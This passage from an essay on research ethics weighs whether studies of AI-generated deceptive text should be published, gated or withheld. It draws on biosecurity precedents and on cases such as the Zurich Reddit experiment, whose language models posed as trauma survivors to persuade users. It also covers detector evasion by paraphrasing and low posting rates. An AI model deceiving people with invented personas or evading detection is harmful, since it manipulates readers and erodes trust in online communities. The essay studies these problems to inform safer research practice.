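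The move from lists to judgement has had drawbacks. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, worries the policy could be too lax or too strict. About half of the 40 projects paused since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the microbiology society ASM expects the policy to hamper the response to future outbreaks.

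Purely computational research is mostly exempt from the ban, even if it uses software to design new pathogens, but the exemption ends when somebody proposes to make one. So even in biology, the strictest rules apply to laboratory work. Deceptive-text research has no step equivalent to making an organism from a digital design.

### Protein design and tiered release

In October 2025, *Science* published a computational study by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, who had found a way to do what the board could not arrange in 2012. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* examined the software that DNA manufacturers use to spot dangerous orders by comparing them with known toxins and pathogens. AI design tools can rewrite a protein toxin's sequence while trying to preserve its shape and function, so the software may miss it. A propagandist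 does something similar by paraphrasing a text to get it past a detector.

The project began with the poison ricin. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that Wittmann, Horvitz and the biochemist David Baker prepared rewritten ricin sequences for a workshop in 2023 and sent them to four DNA companies. Nearly all of the potentially harmful ones passed the companies' screening. A White House biosecurity official who read their paper at the workshop advised them not to distribute it.

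The team expanded the test to more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins. Before publishing, it told the developers of the screening software about the weakness and worked with them on a fix. The updated programs caught about 97% of the variants that a computer predicted were most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory for this test to check those predictions.

Reporting the weakness privately was ordinary coordinated disclosure, which was possible because the screening software has vendors. Deciding what to do with the data was harder. According to The Tech, *Science* at first rejected the paper as too vague to reproduce, which is a reasonable complaint about any redacted paper.

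The team sorted its data and code into tiers by how dangerous they were, and gave the sensitive ones to IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation based in Geneva. Researchers who want access apply to IBBIS, which considers who they are and what they plan to do. Those it approves sign an agreement. The arrangement allows IBBIS to release material once the danger has passed, and provides for a successor if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes an endowment meant to pay for the programme permanently. Its authors believe that no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information before.

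This case was easier than H5N1 because the custodian already existed, the screening companies had a fix, and far fewer people needed the data than would have needed to know which flu mutations to look for. To judge whether the arrangement works, we would want to know how many people apply, how long they wait and how many IBBIS turns away.

### How far text resembles a pathogen

Some ethicists have proposed treating research on text generators and language models as dual-use, as biologists do with research on dangerous pathogens. They argue that the amount of harm matters more than whether its source is biological. Machine-written disinformation could leave people unable to make informed choices about their lives or their votes, which is serious even if nobody dies. They also point out that the debate over GPT-2 was almost entirely about release, while biologists try to intervene at every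 stage, from choosing what to study to limiting the damage afterwards.

The second point seems right and useful. The first is right about what counts as dual use, but the kind of harm still affects which precautions make sense. Suppose a virus paper has a one-in-100,000 chance of enabling a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, which could justify banning the experiment even though it would almost certainly do no harm. A phishing paper is more likely to do some harm, but each fraudster who uses it can rob only a limited number of people. Researchers can therefore publish most of it, see what happens and adjust, which would be reckless with a pandemic virus.

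Diffuse harm may go unnoticed. An engineered pandemic would be obvious, even if people argued for years about its origin. A slow loss of trust in the news has many causes and no clear starting date, so it is less likely to prompt a government to act. An influence operation that changed a close election would fall somewhere between the two.

Anyone who wants to misuse a virus paper needs a laboratory, the right materials and practical skill that papers rarely convey, so governments can still intervene after publication. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy of 5 November 2026 under which federally funded scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters. Machines that print DNA in the laboratory must not run jobs that a screening program has not approved. The policy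 takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't cover privately funded buyers.

A propagandist needs only a computer and a language model. The closest equivalent to screening DNA orders is monitoring by AI companies, which doesn't cover downloaded models. Published methods for generating deceptive text are therefore easier to misuse than published methods for altering viruses, but withholding them achieves less because they are usually easier to reinvent. Ethicists who favour the comparison with biology treat the ease of producing deceptive text as a reason for similar oversight, but it is at least as strong a reason to doubt that such oversight would work.

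Ethicists have already adapted an older list of worrying biological experiments to language models. Adapting the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy in the same way shows how hard it is to decide which research such a list should cover.

| Outcome barred for pathogens, simplified | Nearest equivalent in text | Useful research it would also cover |
|---|---|---|
| Does more harm | Falsehoods that persuade more people | Measuring how persuasive models are |
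| Defeats immunity or vaccines | Text that fools people who have had training or warnings | Testing whether training works |
| Resists treatment or avoids detection | Text that gets past a detector | Shill and Nandi's tests of detectors |
| Spreads more easily | Text that reaches more readers | Liu and colleagues' study of AI search |
| Infects new hosts | Text that works in another language or on another group | Almost any work on translation |
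| Makes hosts more susceptible | Ways of making readers more trusting | Restoring trust in accurate news |
| Revives an extinct agent | None | – |

Many pathogen studies that fit the first column also have benefits, which is why scientists complain about the policy. The problem is much worse for text. The policy counts an outcome as possible if experts would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood", and almost any successful study of persuasion would meet that standard. Whether the policy covered a study would then depend on whether the harm to society was serious, which people disagree about. Detection researchers would probably suffer first, as tuberculosis researchers have, because they need realistic deceptive text and describe openly how they made it.

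A list of artefacts might work better than a list of topics. "Programs that turn an email address into a phishing email" is much narrower than "research on phishing", and a committee could recognise such a program. The list would need frequent revision, but it would not stop anyone from studying a subject.

**Funding.** The ethicists concede that government funding, biology's main means of control, gives little control over language models, because private companies build most of them and don't depend on grants. This is a good objection to relying on funders to control the models, but it is less convincing for research papers. Universities produce many of the studies of deceptive text, and a funder could ask for a release plan in grant applications. Teams without a grant would escape the requirement, and many such studies are cheap enough to do without one.

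### What could transfer

Early review is probably the most valuable practice to copy. Before starting, a team can ask whether it needs to build the strongest possible attack or whether a weaker one would answer the same question. The researchers who trained a model on measured changes in people's opinions could have decided in advance whether to share the training data, and told the participants. After the experiment, the data exist and the researchers have a career interest in releasing them.

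The full American procedure would be far too slow for research on deceptive text. A 90-day review is tolerable for a virus project that lasts years, but a study of prompts may take only a few weeks, and the models may have changed by the time the reviewers reply. A short discussion with someone outside the team would be enough for most studies. Outside experts could review the few that involve large persuasion datasets or working fraud software.

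Institutional committees would transfer less well in their present form. Much of their work in biology is preventing accidents, and NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend the role of laboratory safety committees from genetic engineering to all biohazards. A dataset of propaganda poses no risk of infection. A committee for deceptive text would need people who know how fraudsters and propagandists work, and most universities have few of them.

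An outside custodian could take over the access decisions that authors now make themselves. Czybik and colleagues decide who may have their phishing code, so access depends on a few researchers who may change jobs or lose interest. They also have to judge strangers' motives while having a stake in who uses and cites their work. A body like IBBIS could make these decisions more consistently, and could still be making them in ten years. But a custodian costs money, so using one makes sense only for material that is both dangerous and hard to rebuild.

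Expiry dates on withholding may suit research on deceptive text even better than biology. Dangerous biological information can become more usable as making DNA gets cheaper and more people learn how to do it. Most methods for producing deceptive text become obsolete as ordinary models improve. Authors who withhold a phishing program could promise to release it once a freely available model can write equally effective emails from a plain request. Since they might never check, they could also set a date, perhaps two years away, when the program becomes public unless somebody gives a reason to keep withholding it.

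## What can authors hold back, and does holding back work?

An expiry date is one option between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) describe many others in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, which covers generated audio, video and images as well as text. They hoped that a longer list of options would make the argument over "open" and "closed" research less polarised.

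Authors can choose what to release, when to release it and who receives it. They can release anything from a finished program to a paper that explains only the concept. The release can happen on a fixed date, after a review held every couple of months, or once an event makes secrecy pointless, such as another team publishing the same technique. Authors can give the work to everyone, to people who apply one by one, or to organisations that have passed an audit. Some researchers have also released code that they deliberately made hard for non-experts to use.

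### How easily a deceiver could use it

Before choosing what to hold back, authors need to know what obstacles a deceiver would face in misusing the artefact. Ovadya and Whittlestone ask whether the deceiver can find somebody with the right skills, whether the published material is enough to reproduce the capability, how much of it the deceiver would have to change, and whether it fits into something the deceiver already does, which they call "slottability".

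A phishing template is easy to misuse by all of these tests, because a fraudster only has to fill in some blanks and send the emails much as before. The conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues collected are harder to misuse, since a propagandist would need someone who can train models and a way to get people into long chats. But the template is also much easier to replace, so withholding it achieves less than withholding the conversations.

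Ovadya and Whittlestone also warn against being reassured by a lack of misuse so far. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression in a video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product. A single convenient program could change that, and nobody could withdraw it once it was released.

| Option | Whom it mainly stops | How it fails | What it costs honest researchers |
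|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted prompts | People who can paste a prompt but not write one | The paper describes the prompt well enough to rewrite it | They can't check that the experiment was fair |
| Aggregate results only | People who want the texts themselves | The finding may be the useful part | They can't reanalyse the data or train a detector |
| Data on request | Anyone whose email the authors ignore or refuse | A liar writes a plausible email | Long waits and unequal treatment |
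| Gated access, for approved applicants only | People without credentials or patience | Vetting is weak, or one recipient leaks the files | Applications, and somebody has to review them |
| Interface access | People who want to alter the program or run it privately | Fake accounts, or copying through many queries | They can't inspect it, and it may close |
| Delay | Anyone who depends on the paper, for a while | Somebody else publishes first | Checks and defences also come later |
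| Research-only licence | Companies with lawyers | Deceivers ignore it | Commercial defenders stay away |
| Defence before attack | People whose method the defence blocks | Deceivers test their text against the defence | They can't yet check the defence against the attack |

### What the paper still gives away

Authors who cut prompts or texts from a paper may still leave in the part that is useful for deception. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 214,646 fact-checked claims and identified which persuasion strategies tend to appear together. They then used a language model to simulate readers, and tested whether knowing these patterns helps a writer deceive and helps readers resist. When GPT-4o was given the patterns, the simulated readers found its false claims slightly more believable, at 2.94 on a seven-point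 scale compared with 2.68 without them. When the readers were given the patterns too, believability fell below 2.68. Learning the patterns helped real people less. Among 749 Americans, it did not significantly improve the main measure of how well they told true claims from false, though it helped with unfamiliar claims.

Guo and colleagues withhold the labelled claims, their prompts and the 2,000 false claims they generated for the attack test, and consider requests case by case. But the most effective prompts drew on general patterns that the paper publishes in a chart. Topic-specific patterns, which an attacker would need the labelled claims to work out, did not make the prompts more effective. The restriction therefore prevents people from copying the prompts but does little to stop them from using the chart to write their own. Publishing the chart was still reasonable, because the defence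 depends on it.

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) added made-up propaganda campaigns to messages from 195 real Telegram channels to see which detectors would find them. Software that looks for identical posts identified the copied campaigns perfectly, but did no better than chance once a model reworded each post. Software that compares meanings caught reworded campaigns that posted four times a day on each channel. When they posted only once a day, an analyst checking the ten most suspicious channels would find one campaign channel at most. Warning platforms about this weakness would probably also show propagandists that they can avoid detection by posting less often.

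Antonakaki and Ioannidis publish the detector code, the results and a list of which channels belonged to a campaign. They withhold the posts and prompts, though researchers can ask for the program that generated the posts, so nobody else can test a new text detector on the same posts without asking. Their better precaution was to base the posts only on invented organisations, invented outlets or vague rumours, with links to web addresses reserved for examples, so the posts would be of little use to a real campaign even if they leaked.

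Authors can sometimes let others check their results while keeping the risky text private. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) studies how debate leads copies of a model to adopt or abandon correct answers. Anyone can recompute the main results from the public files, but access to the text tuned to convince models of wrong answers is restricted, so outsiders can't check that text.

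### Data "available on request"

Data available only on request are often impossible to get. The closest evidence comes from research on detecting lies in what people say or write. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (2026) reports that 46 of 134 datasets were online and that 11 of the 82 authors contacted about the rest replied. Three supplied data, four no longer had it, three could not share it because of restrictions, and one sent a link that did not work.

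Those authors had not necessarily promised anyone their data, but authors who do promise are not much better at sharing. *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* covers 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had said they were willing to share their data, and only 122 (6.8%) did. In *Data sharing statements*, a study of clinical journals, 43 (10%) of the 419 authors who had offered data on request were able or willing to provide it, and another 49 set conditions. The highest rate is in *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), whose authors obtained 18 of 35 datasets (51%).

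Low response rates do keep data from deceivers, but only by accident. If authors answer 7 requests in 100 without looking closely at who is asking, they turn away 93% of fraudsters and the same share of people building detectors. Vetting is useful only to the extent that it turns away a larger share of the fraudsters. The clinical authors who refused mostly cited legal limits, ownership, confidentiality or continuing use of the data, not the risk of misuse. Authors who withhold text to keep it from deceivers may answer requests more conscientiously, but there seems to be no evidence either way.

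Holding material back also affects some researchers more than others. *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* reports that 29% of requests to authors of brain-imaging studies produced something useful, and that a reply was less likely when the two sides did not know each other. This puts newcomers without contacts at a disadvantage, even if they are honest. Withholding hinders defensive work too. The team that built *Four Shades of Life Sciences* (2025), a dataset for detecting disinformation, had to leave out a suitable collection of health news because its authors never answered repeated requests.

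### Gates, interfaces and licences

To restrict access properly, authors need someone whose job is to answer requests. Ovadya and Whittlestone complained that researchers were checking applicants by "error-prone ad-hoc Googling", and proposed shared vetting systems so that one check could give an applicant access to many collections. This would save work for applicants and authors, but a mistaken approval would give the wrong person access to more material.

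Restricted access becomes less secure as more people receive it. If each of 30 teams, roughly the number that received the restricted Grover model, had an independent 2% chance of leaking the files (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 45%. Restricted access therefore suits material that few people need, or that only has to stay private for a year or two.

Interface access, the arrangement OpenAI chose for GPT-3, avoids this problem. But researchers who build a phishing program would have to pay for a server and monitor it for abuse, which a company can do more easily than a doctoral student whose funding is about to end.

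Licences take almost no effort to add, which may explain their popularity. *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026) releases labels for disinformation narratives but states that they are "not intended as training data" for systems that generate or amplify such narratives. People who intend to deceive can ignore these statements, and even well-meaning people often lose track of licence terms.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains in which a dataset was used to train a model and an application used that model. Where all three had a recognised licence, permissive terms survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases. No category of licence that imposed obligations survived in more than 7% of cases. One image dataset barred commercial use and altered versions, but none of the 89 models trained on it kept those terms. An earlier audit by Jewitt,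 Li and colleagues (2025), *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that non-commercial terms passed from dataset to model about one time in five.

These audits track labels, not behaviour, so an application that lost the label may still happen to comply with the original terms. But somebody who downloads a model three steps removed from a propaganda dataset will probably never learn that the dataset was meant only for researchers. A licence can still give authors grounds for a complaint against a company that breaks its terms, if they find out about the breach.

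### Releasing the defence first

Publishing a defence before the attack can also help forgers, who can check their work against a published detector, as they could with Grover's. In *FakeSpotter*, Spitale and Germani (2026) built a tool that has a language model score a text on 19 features, such as emotional language, threatening villains and logical fallacies, then estimates the risk that the text is viral misinformation. They restricted access to parts of the tool, including reusable prompts, detailed scoring rubrics, thresholds and feature weights. Researchers can apply for access if they state a purpose and agree not to pass the material on or use it to develop ways of evading detection.

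It is unclear how much protection this offers. The paper lists all 19 features. Spitale and Germani name detailed rubrics among the things to withhold, but they write elsewhere that the rubrics are "available in the public repository". They also argue that evasion would be self-defeating, because a text without manipulative features would spread less well. That argument is plausible for crude conspiracy stories but less convincing for a sober, well-written falsehood, and they have yet to test the tool on text designed to fool it.

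Publishing the defence before the attack works better when the defence is a habit or a rule than when it is a detector. A fraudster gains little from knowing that a company phones to confirm every change of bank details. Authors with a detector can at least give it to platforms privately before they publish the attack.

### Rebuilding a method from the paper

Withholding code protects people only while the method is hard to reimplement from the paper. That was never a strong barrier. In one long effort that ended in 2019, people reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code. Doing so took skill and time, but AI agents are now reducing the need for both.

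In April 2025, the best agent in *PaperBench* (2025) averaged 21.0% of the available marks for replicating recent papers from scratch. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, requiring agents to reproduce a paper's central number to within a stated tolerance. It tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

| What the authors had released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
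|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data, no weights | 27% |
| Data, no code | 15% |

Missing code clearly made the task harder, though each row covers different papers, which may explain some of the gap. The 15% probably understates what a determined deceiver could do. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. Many failures looked like carelessness, since the agents often wrote the method without checking any of it against the paper, and failed runs used an average of only 29% of their computing budget. A fraudster also doesn't need to match a published number, because a phishing program with an 8% click rate instead of 10% still works.

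Better supervision seems to help agents replicate papers without the original authors' code. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) forbade their agents to use that code, but made them record evidence for each result and pass outside checks before they could stop. All 12 runs, on four papers, finished and matched all 158 results they had set out to reproduce. The agents chose which results to aim for and what counted as a match, which makes this less impressive. The papers also covered well-known methods, so the models had probably seen other people's code for them.

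A developer might train its agents to refuse to build phishing programs. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent that did best when code was available, has public weights, so a criminal can run it without a company monitoring its use. A run costs $12 on average, so they could also afford several attempts.

However, agents can't rebuild everything from a paper. The papers in the group without code all used public datasets, but no agent can recover thousands of measured changes of opinion, or experts' judgements of real propaganda, from a description of how researchers collected them. Authors who want to withhold something that will still be scarce in two years should consider the data they collected from people first and their code second.

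### One dataset, three release plans

Suppose a team has a model write 10,000 false news articles about politics and health, then pays readers to rate how believable each one is. Other researchers could train a detector on the collection, but a propagandist could also use it to fill a fake news site and promote the articles that readers rated most believable.

The articles would save a propagandist little work, because Yao and colleagues got these false stories from simple requests, such as one for a report on Kobe Bryant, the late basketball player, rejoining the Lakers. The ratings would save more, since collecting them again would cost $25,000, at five ratings per article and 50 cents per rating.

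The team could publish all of its articles, ratings and prompts. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026) took a fairly open approach with financial misinformation, publishing its false rewrites of news articles along with the company's stock symbol, the date and a link to the original. Full release lets every detector team start at once and test on the same articles. *The Verification Crisis* (2026) calls for an open repository of real and synthetic content for much the same reason. But a propagandist would also get the ratings and could train a model to write like the most believable articles, and nobody could reverse the release.

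The team could gate the full set by publishing its findings and 1,000 articles about invented people and places, and leaving the rest with an outside custodian that must answer applications within a month. This would keep the ratings from casual misusers. But a detector trained on the public sample might learn to recognise invented names instead of machine writing, and the custodian costs money. If the team saved that money by handling requests itself, and shared data as often as researchers in other fields who had promised to, between 7 and 51 of every 100 honest applicants would get the collection.

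**The team could keep the texts and test other people's detectors.** Researchers would send in their software, and the team would run it on the hidden articles and return a score. Outsiders couldn't leak the articles because they would never receive them. The scores would also be more trustworthy, because nobody could train a detector on the test articles. But the drawbacks are serious. Nobody else could use the articles for training, outsiders would have to trust that the team labelled them correctly, and the service would end when the team stopped running it.

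The team could release some parts of the collection and restrict others. It could publish 8,000 articles without ratings and keep 2,000 for testing other people's detectors. It could also restrict access to the individual ratings. If the team had chosen the articles because they evaded detectors, or had used the ratings to train the model to be more convincing, the articles would no longer be easy to replace. Access to them should then be restricted too.

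## When may a study deceive people, and should its results be published?

Some researchers test deceptive text on people who don't know they are in a study. Withholding the prompts or the data afterwards doesn't help those people. Whether to run such a study is a separate question from whether to publish its results once they exist, but people often confuse the two when they argue about the best-known cases.

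### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

People on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich had language models write replies and posted them from accounts that looked like ordinary users' accounts. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the team did not tell the forum's members or volunteer moderators.

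According to the team's anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, software randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. Models drafted 16 possible replies, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

| Who replied | What the reply was based on | Comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | The post, plus the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, guessed from their last 100 posts and comments | 18.0% |
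| AI, generic | The post alone | 16.8% |
| AI, community-aligned | The post, using a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% |
| Human members | Whatever they liked | 2.7% |

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* counts 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, excluding posts that later disappeared from the forum. It concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as the human baseline. Personalising the replies made no clear difference.

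Many replies described invented lives. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account posing as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a Black man criticising Black Lives Matter and a third as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The team had instructed the model not to lie about facts and real events but said it was "allowed to make up a persona", according to a prompt quoted in Willison (2025), *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. As Willison points out, this spoils the comparison with human members. The result may only show that people who can invent a moving personal story win more arguments than people who stick to their own.

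The draft also reports that no user suggested that AI had written the comments, and warns that networks of such accounts could blend into online communities. According to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, the researchers later said that 21 of their original 34 accounts were shadow-banned within two weeks, which means that other members could not see their posts. The draft leaves this out. Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the team came forward (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a* program asks why, in that case, Reddit waited for the moderators to complain before banning the accounts.

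### What the university, the moderators and Reddit did

The university's ethics committee for the arts and social sciences had received the plan in April 2024, as one of four related studies. It called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. They broke those rules when they ran the study. In their draft, the researchers say that the committee approved the study, but the university says the committee gives only non-binding recommendations.

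The researchers told the moderators after collecting their data. The moderators told the forum on 26 April 2025, after complaining to the university and asking it to block publication. The ethics committee formally warned the principal investigator but judged the risks minimal. It replied that "suppressing publication is not proportionate to the importance of the insights", as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*.

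Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and announced formal legal demands. Within days the researchers apologised, decided not to publish and promised never to use the dataset again. The university said its committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

The university later distanced itself from the project, telling Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers were responsible (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). The departure is hard to reconcile with the formal warning, unless the warning went to somebody else. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation. Neither the university nor Reddit appears to have announced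 how the internal inquiry or the legal demands ended.

### Was the deception justified?

The researchers' main defence was that deception made the study more realistic. People who have agreed to take part in a study, often for money, may not behave like people who don't know someone is trying to persuade them, and a propagandist would target the second group. The team also argued that the threat was serious enough to justify breaking the rules, that it had checked every comment, and that members of this forum ask for counterarguments. Its accounts posted about 10 to 15 comments a day in a forum that gets about 7,000.

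*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) is good evidence for the point about realism. Some participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36, or about 21 points. Experiments that assign people to a persuasive conversation can therefore be badly misleading about everyday life, though in this case they exaggerated the danger. Kalla also used a purpose-built chatbot, which made it possible to measure covert persuasion without infiltrating an existing community.

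Ethics committees sometimes allow research without consent. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions in American federal rules: the risk must be minimal, the waiver must not harm people's rights or welfare, the research must not be practicable without the waiver, and the researchers must inform people afterwards where appropriate. The Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), adds that participants should be able to withdraw their data and that researchers need permission from whoever looks after the community, such as the administration of a school.

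The Zurich experiment fails several of these tests. Hurst thinks the fake trauma counsellor probably meant the study was not low-risk, since people don't face that kind of risk in daily life. The researchers checked each comment for harm, but this gave little protection because they had decided in advance that invented identities were acceptable. The moderators say they would have refused permission, but a refusal by the people entitled to decide doesn't make the research impracticable in the relevant sense.

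Hurst admits that, on the committee, she might not have foreseen that the models would pose as abuse victims. A committee could have found this out by reading the prompts and a sample of the output.

The experiment also harmed people who never argued with a bot. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, by Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, adds that the experiment misrepresented the marginalised groups whose members the bots impersonated. All three still want researchers to run experiments on the public, provided the research is done openly.

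### The Linux patches and GPT-4chan

Two earlier cases raised similar problems. In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, of the University of Minnesota, wanted to show that a malicious contributor could slip security flaws into Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers. They used false names to email the maintainers a handful of small patches that looked useful but would have introduced a weakness. They planned to point out each flaw before anyone added the patch. The university's review board decided that this was not research on human subjects, although the experiment depended on whether human reviewers would notice the flaws.

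The maintainers found out what had happened. In April 2021, after the same research group sent more poor patches, a senior maintainer banned contributions from the whole university. Volunteers then rechecked more than 400 of the university's earlier patches, most of which were fine. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted. They wrote that they did not want it to be a model for research on the community. Sen and colleagues note that the case led to calls for new ethics boards in computer science.

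This deception was easier to avoid than the one on Reddit. Companies often hire people to attack their systems with managers' permission but without telling the staff being tested. Wu and Lu could likewise have asked a few senior maintainers to authorise the test and stop any bad patch, without changing how the other reviewers behaved.

GPT-4chan was closer to a stunt than a study. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned a freely available model on more than three years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racism. He then had it post there more than 30,000 times in a few days without telling the board's users. Some became suspicious and argued about who was a bot, but they made no organised complaint like those from Reddit or the Linux maintainers. But several hundred AI researchers signed a letter condemning what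 he had done.

Kilcher also published the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The site first restricted access and then disabled downloads, but by then the model had been downloaded more than 1,000 times. The deception on 4chan ended when the bots stopped posting, but anyone with a copy of the weights could start it again somewhere else. Abusive posts could do more harm there than on a forum already full of abuse.

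### Designs that ask first

Researchers can often get close to the same answer with people who have agreed to take part. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants consented to a conversation without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine. This design is enough to compare the two, which was the Zurich team's main question.

People can also consent to a study that withholds some details until the end. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the consent form included a warning that the researchers would not describe every detail at the start and would explain more at the end. Participants then talked to an AI assistant with a hidden incentive, which the researchers revealed afterwards. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a real e-book with the help of a chatbot that, in one version, secretly promoted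 sponsored titles. After a debriefing about the sponsored titles, they chose again, so nobody had to keep a book they had picked because of hidden advertising. Another version disclosed the promotion, so the researchers could see how much the secrecy mattered.

Studies that may leave people with false beliefs need a more careful debriefing than studies that influence a purchase. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments in which Costello and colleagues warned participants beforehand that some information might be inaccurate. Everyone whose chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory had to complete a correction before leaving. Debriefing people is much harder on a public forum, where many read a comment without replying and researchers cannot reach them.

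The moderators of r/ChangeMyView pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. Testing on a copy deceives nobody, but the original poster never sees the reply, so researchers can measure only how persuasive other people find it. A disclosed survey like Francia and colleagues' can't show what people do when they are busy and not expecting a trick. None of these designs can fully measure whether a community would notice an intruder, because people who know they are in a study are probably more alert.

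Researchers could ask a community to authorise the deception in general terms. Czybik and colleagues did something similar with their announced phishing exercise. A forum could announce that some comments over the next three months will come from AI, and let members opt out. The warning would make people more suspicious, so the results would probably understate the effect of a real campaign. Some forums would refuse, and researchers would then have to find another community or drop the study.

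### Results that already exist

Refusing to publish an unethical study can't undo the deception. The Zurich committee argued similarly that the harm was small and already done, and that the findings were important. If the results could help platforms protect people, wasting them might even seem disrespectful to the people who were deceived.

This argument depends on the quality of the results. Here the invented identities confounded the main comparison, more than half of the posts dropped out of the analysis, and a delta, which is awarded publicly, can reflect politeness as well as a changed mind. Given these problems, and since other researchers have now compared AI and human persuaders with their participants' consent, science lost little when the team decided not to publish.

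Publication also rewards researchers. The Zurich draft describes its study as the first large-scale field experiment on the persuasiveness of language models. One likely reason nobody had done one before is that other researchers followed the rules, so crediting the team for its originality would penalise those other researchers for asking permission. A university could avoid this by publishing a useful finding without the researchers' names.

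The moderators argued to the university that publication "would dramatically encourage further intrusion by researchers". This is plausible if researchers decide what to try by looking at what journals accept, but the public anger and the threat of legal action probably deterred them more than withholding one paper would.

*Reject Nazi Data*, a letter by Siekevitz to The Scientist, calls it "barbarism" to use results from experiments on people without their knowledge or consent, and puts Nazi experiments on prisoners in the same category as American tests on an unsuspecting public. An advantage of a ban on using such results is that nobody could get around it by claiming that their results are important. But it would treat a misleading comment on Reddit the same as torture, and it would require people to ignore a real danger because of how somebody discovered it.

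Letting the affected community decide has problems too. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* reports that one team retracted a paper based on Reddit posts after extensive complaints, and apologised for the distress it had caused. That may have been right in their case, but giving every community this power would let a forum of conspiracy theorists or a network of propagandists suppress research about itself.

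Not publishing the Zurich study also failed to keep its results private. Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft after the researchers blocked access to it, and news outlets around the world reported the 18% success rate. Other researchers can't check that figure because the team has promised not to use the dataset again. A short public report by the university on the hidden accounts, the instruction to invent identities and the missing posts would correct the record without giving the team a publication.

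## Who decides, and who checks the decision?

The Zurich ethics committee could advise the researchers but not stop them. Researchers who study deceptive text usually have similar freedom to decide what they publish. University boards, conferences and journals can object, but each considers only part of the problem, often once the paper is already online.

### University ethics boards

University ethics boards, called institutional review boards in the United States, mostly protect study participants. Partnership on AI, whose experts reviewed the plan to release CTRL, points out that these boards generally act before research starts, not just before publication. Under US federal rules, they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings.

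A review board's approval is weak evidence that a paper is safe to publish. When the board at Brigham Young University approved the text-message study by Francia and colleagues, its job was to protect the participants, not the public. A study in which a model writes propaganda may never go to a board if it has no human participants.

### Conferences before and after 2020

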